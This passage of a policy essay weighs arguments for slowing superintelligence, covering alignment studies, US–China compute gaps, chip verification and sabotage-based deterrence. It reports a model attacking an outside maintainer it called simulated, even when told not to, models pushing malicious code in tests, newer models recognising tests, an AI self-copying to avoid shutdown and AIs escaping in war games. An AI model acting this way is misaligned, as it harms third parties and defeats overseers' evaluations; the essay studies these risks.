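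Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was an honest mistake. They restarted the model in a simulation shortly before the attack and edited its notes, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four, the model usually replied, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

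They then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, while the company's later models did so in 1 percent or fewer. OpenAI's models did so more often as they became more capable, from 0 percent for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's improvement is very strong evidence for Aschenbrenner's view. One of the company's models had a dangerous fault, and within months its newer models hardly showed it. If developers can do this repeatedly, a few months at the right moment could make superintelligence much safer.

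But the newer models also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment. This possibility appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether the later models are better aligned or just better at recognising a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing about this. If the models have mostly learned to spot tests, another year of the same work would improve their scores without making anyone safer. Kokotajlo describes this kind of hidden fault.

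OpenAI's results are ambiguous too. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave differently in a real network. It still acted outside its instructions, and I wouldn't want to rely on a system that stays within them only when it thinks the victims are real.

Both investigations depended on models reasoning in readable text, which future models may not do. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. A delay that kept AI at its present level would give researchers longer to use those properties. If companies kept building stronger systems during the delay, the properties could still be lost.

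### Better tools and faster researchers

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, may give researchers another way to check a system when its behaviour and written reasoning no longer provide enough evidence. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives a reason to think interpretability could keep working after behavioural tests fail. A more capable model can pretend better during a test, but it won't necessarily get better at not thinking about the test.

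Aschenbrenner's hope for a lie detector depends on the same idea. But the Anthropic researcher lists interpretability among the things people still need to develop, and Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, about two years away. The argument supports Aschenbrenner on which methods might work, but it doesn't show that they will be ready in time.

Many people inside the AI companies also think automated research could come soon. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter of July 2026, 1,386 employees wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close. According to 80,000 Hours, the length of the coding tasks AI can complete alone appears to be growing faster than exponentially, as *AI 2027* predicted, but the best systems now do too well on METR's test for it to measure the trend reliably.

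Aschenbrenner sees agents that can work alone for longer as early versions of the researchers who are supposed to solve alignment. Hendrycks and his co-authors see them as a sign that a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, is getting closer. Both can be right, in which case the outcome depends on whether safety research speeds up as much as the rest of AI research. It might speed up less, because its errors can be harder to detect. Faulty code often fails to run, but a mistaken proof that a system is honest might go unnoticed for years.

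Suppose automation makes capabilities research three times as fast and alignment research only one and a half times as fast. In a year, capabilities would advance as much as they would have in three years at the old pace, and alignment as much as it would have in one and a half. When AI reached that level, safety researchers would have done only half as much work as they would have without automation. Governments could make up the difference by slowing capabilities research, or by moving computing power from it to safety research, as Kokotajlo has recommended.

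### What a six-week delay buys

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must advance capabilities slowly enough for "risk prevention" to keep up. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero* (2026) reports. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict text. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on improving future ones.

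The AI Futures Project modelled the six-week postponement and found that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls Amodei's post a step in the right direction. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably also require an international agreement.

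The waiting period could matter more, because it would apply to every new AI model. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's latest forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, while the 60-day wait that Amodei wants in law would delay it by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

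The table estimates roughly how much such delays might reduce the risk. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes that a year of safety research multiplies later danger by about 0.36. The table applies that assumption to a starting risk of 75 percent, which is also Lifland's estimate for a race, and assumes that the extra time comes before any of the danger.

| Extra time for safety research | Risk of catastrophe |
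|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| 2.5 days | 74.8% |
| 37 days | 71% |
| 126 days | 62% |
| 1 year | 39% |
| 2 years | 16% |

Even on these generous assumptions, two or three extra days would do almost nothing to reduce the risk, while four months would reduce it by a useful amount. The table's later rows are probably too optimistic. They imply that six years would bring the risk below 1 percent, but Lifland puts the risk of takeover at 28 percent under Plan A, which would gain about that much time. Some of that risk comes from the chance that the deal collapses, but he presumably also thinks each additional year would help less than the table implies.

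Anthropic says it is using the six weeks to improve security and alignment. If it finds an important fault, the benefit could be much larger than a delay of two or three days suggests, because the model measures only when dangerous AI arrives, not how safe it is. Someone who agrees with Aschenbrenner might value the pause for this reason, but might want Anthropic to save most of it for when its systems are closer to automating research.

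The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks even the principle is inadequate. He had earlier compared the AI race to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he writes that Amodei now proposes slowing to about 85. The comparison assumes that the driver can't see the edge at any speed. If the driver could see it in time at a lower speed, a partial slowdown might help, though five kilometres an hour is still very little.

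### Why long arguments change few minds

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics in April and May 2023 to try to settle disagreements like these through discussion. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, and two were specialists.

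The two groups spent eight weeks reading, debating and making forecasts. The sceptics worked a median of 80 hours and the worried group a median of 31. Over the eight weeks, the worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because AI had begun to get attention from officials and the public, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

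Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Both groups gave about a 90 percent chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields by 2100. But the worried group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. Their median probabilities for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40 percent for the worried group and 30 percent for the sceptics.

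The two groups also started from different views of the world. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group thought of the large animals that died out when a more intelligent species, humans, arrived. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for questions that events would answer by 2030 and that might reduce the disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or roughly one percentage point.

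This doesn't carry over directly to Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo, who agree that superintelligence is probably close. The study's definition was also narrower than most of theirs, covering extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, but not a loss of control that leaves people alive and prosperous. The two men do disagree about how often AI will develop dangerous goals and how well society will respond, which were among the main sources of disagreement between the study's groups. As evidence, the sceptics wanted real-world demonstrations of harmful behaviour, while the worried group cared most about progress in alignment research. The incidents of July 2026 may therefore have influenced people like the sceptics more than people like Kokotajlo, who already expected such incidents.

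### What should change their minds

Optimists should worry if AI researchers vouch for a system that has a serious hidden fault. Developers can test for this by planting faults in some of their own models and having automated auditors look for them without being told which models are faulty. If the auditors regularly missed faults in systems more capable than themselves, Aschenbrenner's plan would fail at the step where people hand the work over, and a few more months probably wouldn't fix that. It would also count against his view if Anthropic's newer models went back to attacking outsiders once testers made the scenarios convincing enough.

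The opposite results should make Kokotajlo less insistent on a decade. The most reassuring results would be auditors catching nearly every planted fault, and models behaving well when nothing in their reasoning or internal activity suggested that they suspected a test. These results would have to come from systems trained for long, independent work, since those are the ones he expects to hide their aims. If the auditors still failed after several years of slower progress, he would have to doubt that even Plan A allows enough time, and a lasting halt would look better than a long slowdown.

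For Hendrycks and his co-authors, the key measure is how much faster AI improves as agents take over the research. Agents could take over most research tasks without speeding up progress much if they still had to wait for computing power and slow experiments. People would then have more time to correct a recursion, in which AI improves AI, and the case for threatening sabotage would be weaker. If progress became several times faster within a few months, even someone who thinks alignment is fairly easy would have good reason to want to slow it.

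## Rival states and the catastrophes weighed against misalignment

Someone who is sure that ten more years would make superintelligence much safer can still oppose a slowdown. They may expect China to use those years to win, or they may fear some other catastrophe more than a misaligned takeover.

### The dangers each author puts first

In the July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo ranked loss of control first among his fears about superintelligence, followed by concentration of power, a third world war, mass unemployment, and misuse by terrorists, criminals or small rogue states. Aschenbrenner ranks misalignment below new weapons, wars and permanent authoritarian rule. Hendrycks and his co-authors list rival states, rogue actors and loss of control without ranking them.

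Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner both fear a permanent dictatorship. Aschenbrenner mostly fears a Chinese one, which gives America a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo mostly fears one led by an American president or CEO with the only army of superintelligent AIs. A company could start by slightly tilting its chatbot's answers before an election, and nobody could prove it. He mentions an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude was more likely to recommend a job when the employer was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. Later, whoever commanded the robots and the AI generals could win a civil war. He says an official who wants to beat China because America is a democracy should also care whether America stays one.

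He admits that his answer on terrorism is even less satisfying than his others because terrorism is last on his list. He expects well-funded defenders with better AI to beat attackers in most fields, but perhaps not in biology, where one effective pathogen might be enough. His team's Plan A would have companies publish nearly all their research, but not the models. Someone who feared engineered pandemics most would find this openness hard to accept, and would probably prefer the chip licences and customer checks in *Superintelligence Strategy*.

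A hypothetical example shows how much the ranking matters. Three advisers all put the risk of takeover by misaligned AI at 20 percent if America races, 10 percent if it attempts a verified slowdown and 15 percent if it relies on deterrence. They disagree only about the risk of other catastrophes, which the table adds to the takeover risk.

| What else the adviser fears | Race | Verified slowdown | Deterrence |
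|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese victory | 20 + 3 = **23%** | 10 + 18 = 28% | 15 + 12 = 27% |
| A dictator at home | 20 + 20 = 40% | 10 + 6 = **16%** | 15 + 15 = 30% |
| War and engineered pandemics | 20 + 20 = 40% | 10 + 14 = 24% | 15 + 4 = **19%** |

Each adviser prefers a different policy. A danger affects the choice only if the policies change its probability, so a large risk that stays the same whatever America does can be left out.

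Kokotajlo thinks a race worsens all three of the dangers that worry him most, so he could be quite wrong about alignment and still want a deal. He tells people who reject two of his reasons that the third may be enough. For Aschenbrenner, a slowdown might help with alignment but could also let China win, so his recommendation depends much more on what China can do than Kokotajlo's does.

### China's computing power

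China is far behind in computing power. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and expect it to stay far behind until at least 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Inner Mongolia centre's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, rising to 141,000 in early 2028.

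One site isn't enough to judge a whole country by, but Huawei's chip production supports the same conclusion. Huawei makes fewer and weaker chips than Nvidia, and Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, calculate that its total output of computing power is roughly 25 times smaller. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to supply their processors with data. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China will supply in 2028, its output that year would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

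Chinese companies have made up some of the difference by renting computing power. The Russian technology site ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), cites a South China Morning Post report that they have remote access to the equivalent of a million H100s in foreign data centres this year and would have 2.8 million by the end of 2027. This year's figure is twelve times the capacity of the Inner Mongolian site.

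That forecast came before a US rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies to have licences for their advanced chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Parekh says the US government and American laboratories acted that month against smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. He puts the American lead at three to six months before these measures and nine months after them. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end.

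A nine-month lead is longer than the two months Aschenbrenner feared in 2024, which he thought would force America to rush, but shorter than the two years he hoped for. If nobody steals the model, it would allow his six-month pause at the critical moment, with three months to spare. Such a lead also weakens the common argument that America can't risk even a modest delay.

The American lead may not last. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, but calls this position fragile because of grid limits, slow permits and political opposition. China has fewer problems with electricity, and Yew and Wen (2026) report in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that the enormous number of power plants it is building could help it narrow the gap. But electricity is little use without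 chips, and fixing a chip industry takes years. China's prospects are therefore poor if superintelligence is two years away, but much better if it is fifteen years away. To an American who cares mainly about staying ahead, a short delay would therefore look low-risk and a decade-long one quite risky.

### Whether China would sign

Kokotajlo thinks China's leaders probably don't take loss of control seriously and believe that time is on their side. As long as that is so, he doesn't expect them to want a deal. They might change their minds after more incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, or if they realise that they won't catch up before superintelligence arrives. China's shortage of chips is a reason for them to conclude this, but it is also a reason for Americans to think the United States is winning. If he had to choose, Kokotajlo would guess that the United States is less likely than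 China to want a deal.

Plan A's terms are also a problem. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, calls it an "enforced tie", which should appeal to the country that is losing. Both countries would raise the limit on AI's abilities at the same time, and everyone could use the resulting systems. However, Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States would keep its lead in computing power throughout. The two countries would have equally capable AI, but the United States could run many more copies of it.

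If AI can do nearly every job, the size of an economy or an army depends largely on how many copies of the AI it has. Alexander warns that if America grew by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, after ten years America would be nine times larger relative to China than at the start. Plan A tries to prevent this with agreed limits on growth, inside special zones that all parties monitor. Some critics doubt that China would sign anything that makes it permanently inferior. They think it would insist on equality and that America would refuse.

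This seems a stronger objection than the usual one about cheating, because better inspections can't make a country accept terms it considers humiliating. A deal might still be possible if America's share of computing power shrank over time, or if fear made both governments care less about their relative position. Kokotajlo's precedent is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which nobody expected until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. The two governments then planned a war together while Soviet spies stole secrets from the Manhattan Project. In his team's war games, American and Chinese players quite often agree to unplug their data centres, but usually after a superintelligent AI has escaped, when it is too late.

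### How inspectors would count chips

An agreement needs something that inspectors can check, and most proposals focus on computing power. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), developers can't train the most advanced AI without huge amounts of it, and it is easier to find than data or algorithms because the hardware fills large buildings.

Plan A would begin by using sales records to trace advanced AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and only a few factories make them, so investigators could follow most of them from the factory to the customer. According to Alexander, the AI 2040 team thinks investigators could trace 98.5 percent. The two governments would then move the chips to licensed sites where each could send auditors, and would post auditors at the factories to track new chips.

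Some verification could start immediately. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. The inspectors would need permission to enter, but no new technology.

It is harder to check what the chips are doing without exposing customers' data and trade secrets. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices on the network cables record the data passing between machines. The operator commits to these records in advance, so it can't change them later. The other side picks random samples, and several independent computers repeat the calculations to check that the chips did what the operator declared. Alexander expects equipment of this kind to take one or two years to develop. 80,000 Hours puts the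 initial cost in the single-digit billions, compared with the $670 billion that the Carnegie Endowment says America's biggest technology companies are spending on computing clusters this year.

Smuggling makes the count less reliable. A paper announced in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The secret Chinese project in *AI 2040* has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. If the upper estimate is right, two or three years of smuggling could supply much of that.

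Kokotajlo adds that the Chinese government may not know where the smuggled chips are. It could sincerely want a deal and still be unable to prove it wasn't hiding them. He thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them, because badly enforced controls create a black market that would make a later agreement harder to check. The November rule doesn't create quite the same problem, since rented chips stay in data centres whose owners know where they are.

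### Cheating and collapse

One *AI 2040* author estimates a chance of around 10 percent that a secret project would match the best human experts undetected before 2040, and "more like 50%" that the deal would dissolve or become significantly weaker by then. The author therefore considers the second outcome about five times as likely as successful cheating, although critics talk mostly about cheating.

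The history of arms control gives this some support. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, until Russia and the United States fell out over Ukraine, and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Neither ended because one side had secretly built an arsenal.

How much a 50 percent chance of collapse hurts the plan depends on what would follow a collapse. Lifland's 28 percent risk of takeover under Plan A should already allow for deals that fail. If the risk is 15 percent when the deal holds (the figure Kokotajlo gave for a total catastrophe), it would have to average 41 percent when the deal fails, well below Lifland's 75 percent for a race. Even if there were no risk when the deal held, the average when it failed would be only 56 percent.

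If these numbers are right, a failed slowdown is safer than none, and a slowdown is worth trying however likely it is to fail. The estimates may come from different people, and "significantly weaker" could mean only that inspections become less frequent. But the result is plausible if several years of alignment research survive the agreement's collapse. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, assumes that America would emerge from a broken agreement without its lead. He and Kokotajlo's team may disagree more about how dangerous the world would be after a treaty failed than about whether one would last.

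Kokotajlo has a good reply to people who think a secret project with a few hundred thousand chips could produce superintelligence in two years. If they are right, he says, the leading companies could do it in a few months with their far larger data centres, and the present race is even more dangerous than he thinks. Fear of small secret projects is therefore a poor reason for those companies to keep racing, though his argument doesn't show that a deal would work.

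Better algorithms are a more serious problem for a long agreement. If researchers learned to train dangerous AI on a university department's hardware, inspectors could no longer find everyone able to do it. One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post therefore wanted to restrict the publication of new methods and have China and the United States place officials in each other's laboratories. Another replied that both governments would then learn of any very efficient method, and each could use it in secret. The deal would survive only if both were too afraid of misalignment to try. Plan A avoids some of this problem by getting most of its progress from more chips instead of better algorithms.

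### Sabotage without a war

*Superintelligence Strategy* relies on rivals being able to detect a dangerous project in time and stop it without starting a war. China can probably detect an American project in time. Kokotajlo assumes that Chinese intelligence services have deeply penetrated all the American AI companies. China may also have the means to sabotage such a project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres depend on Chinese manufacturers for key components, many of which China could tamper with.

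Satellites give both sides some help. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with what companies had announced, and finds enough discrepancies that nobody should rely on the announcements alone. But satellite images can't show whether the chips in a building are answering customers' questions or running an intelligence recursion, so a government needs spies or inspectors to find out.

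False alarms could then be a serious problem. Suppose 5 of 100 large projects are dangerous, and spies correctly flag four of them but also flag one in ten of the harmless projects. Of the 13 or 14 alarms they would raise, roughly 70 percent would be false. If inspections cut the share of harmless projects flagged to one in a hundred, only about 20 percent of the alarms would be false. Without such inspections, a government that attacked after every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects, and its rival might well respond as if a war had begun.

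Zvi calls Plan A's threat to destroy new data centres "a version of MAIM". It should be less likely to start a war, because the two governments would agree on the targets in advance and put them in third countries. But each government would expect to lose its own data centres in return, and the damage would grow as its economy came to depend on AI.

Kokotajlo describes how the threat might fail. A new American president takes office, researchers have made real progress on alignment, and companies say they can now build superintelligence safely. Other governments aren't convinced, but they think things will probably be fine and are "too chicken" to wreck the world economy. America goes ahead, and perhaps the companies are wrong. He argues this is still better than the present race, because people would have had years to study the problem and criticise the companies' evidence.

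He is probably right, but his example shows a weakness in any plan that depends on sabotage. Governments are most likely to act against an obviously reckless project, and would find it much harder to justify attacking one with reassuring test results and a hidden fault, which is the kind of failure Kokotajlo fears most.

### Accords and proposals in late 2026

On 29 September, American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Auditors familiar with these companies would be useful under almost any agreement. But the commitments Reuters describes cover internal controls, not the pace of development, and don't involve China.

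OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further on 30 November. The Next Web reported their proposal that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A measure like that would be a problem even among American companies, and governments that don't trust each other's chip counts would have even more trouble trusting each other's test scores.

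Amodei's two essays on pacing are more encouraging about what companies will do. Kokotajlo doubted in 2025 that the leading developer would slow down, but Anthropic has now chosen to give up at least six weeks. Six weeks is less than a sixth of a nine-month lead over China, but the decision is some evidence that a developer will use part of its lead for safety. It is little evidence of whether China would do the same.

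The United States already has an official dialogue with China on AI. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends using it to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. The November chip rule makes the dialogue more tense, though it may also give China more reason to take part.

### What would settle it

The American and Chinese governments could try a small count of chips before they agree on anything else. Each would declare the chips at a few large data centres and let the other's inspectors check the declaration against sales records, satellite images and the racks. If America refused to let Chinese inspectors in even for a trial, or if China couldn't account for its chips, Aschenbrenner's doubts about treaties would look justified. A successful trial would make it much harder to call an early agreement fanciful, though it wouldn't prove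 that a deal could last ten years.

The same sites could test the case for deterrence. The operators would run ordinary work on some days and a harmless imitation of a recursion on others, and the inspectors would try to tell them apart. If the inspectors were often wrong, a policy of sabotage would be too dangerous to rely on. The gap between American and Chinese models over the next year or two will also give some evidence of how much of its lead the United States would lose by holding back. If American companies slow down and the gap stays at nine months, China probably depends on them more than Aschenbrenner assumed, but if the gap closes quickly, he was right to worry.

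Some of the disagreement would remain, because it concerns how bad the outcomes are. The adviser who feared a Chinese victory counted it as bad as extinction. If she thought it only half as bad, her totals would change to 21.5 percent for racing, 19 percent for the slowdown and 21 percent for deterrence. She would switch from the race to the slowdown without changing any of her probability estimates, including those about China and alignment.
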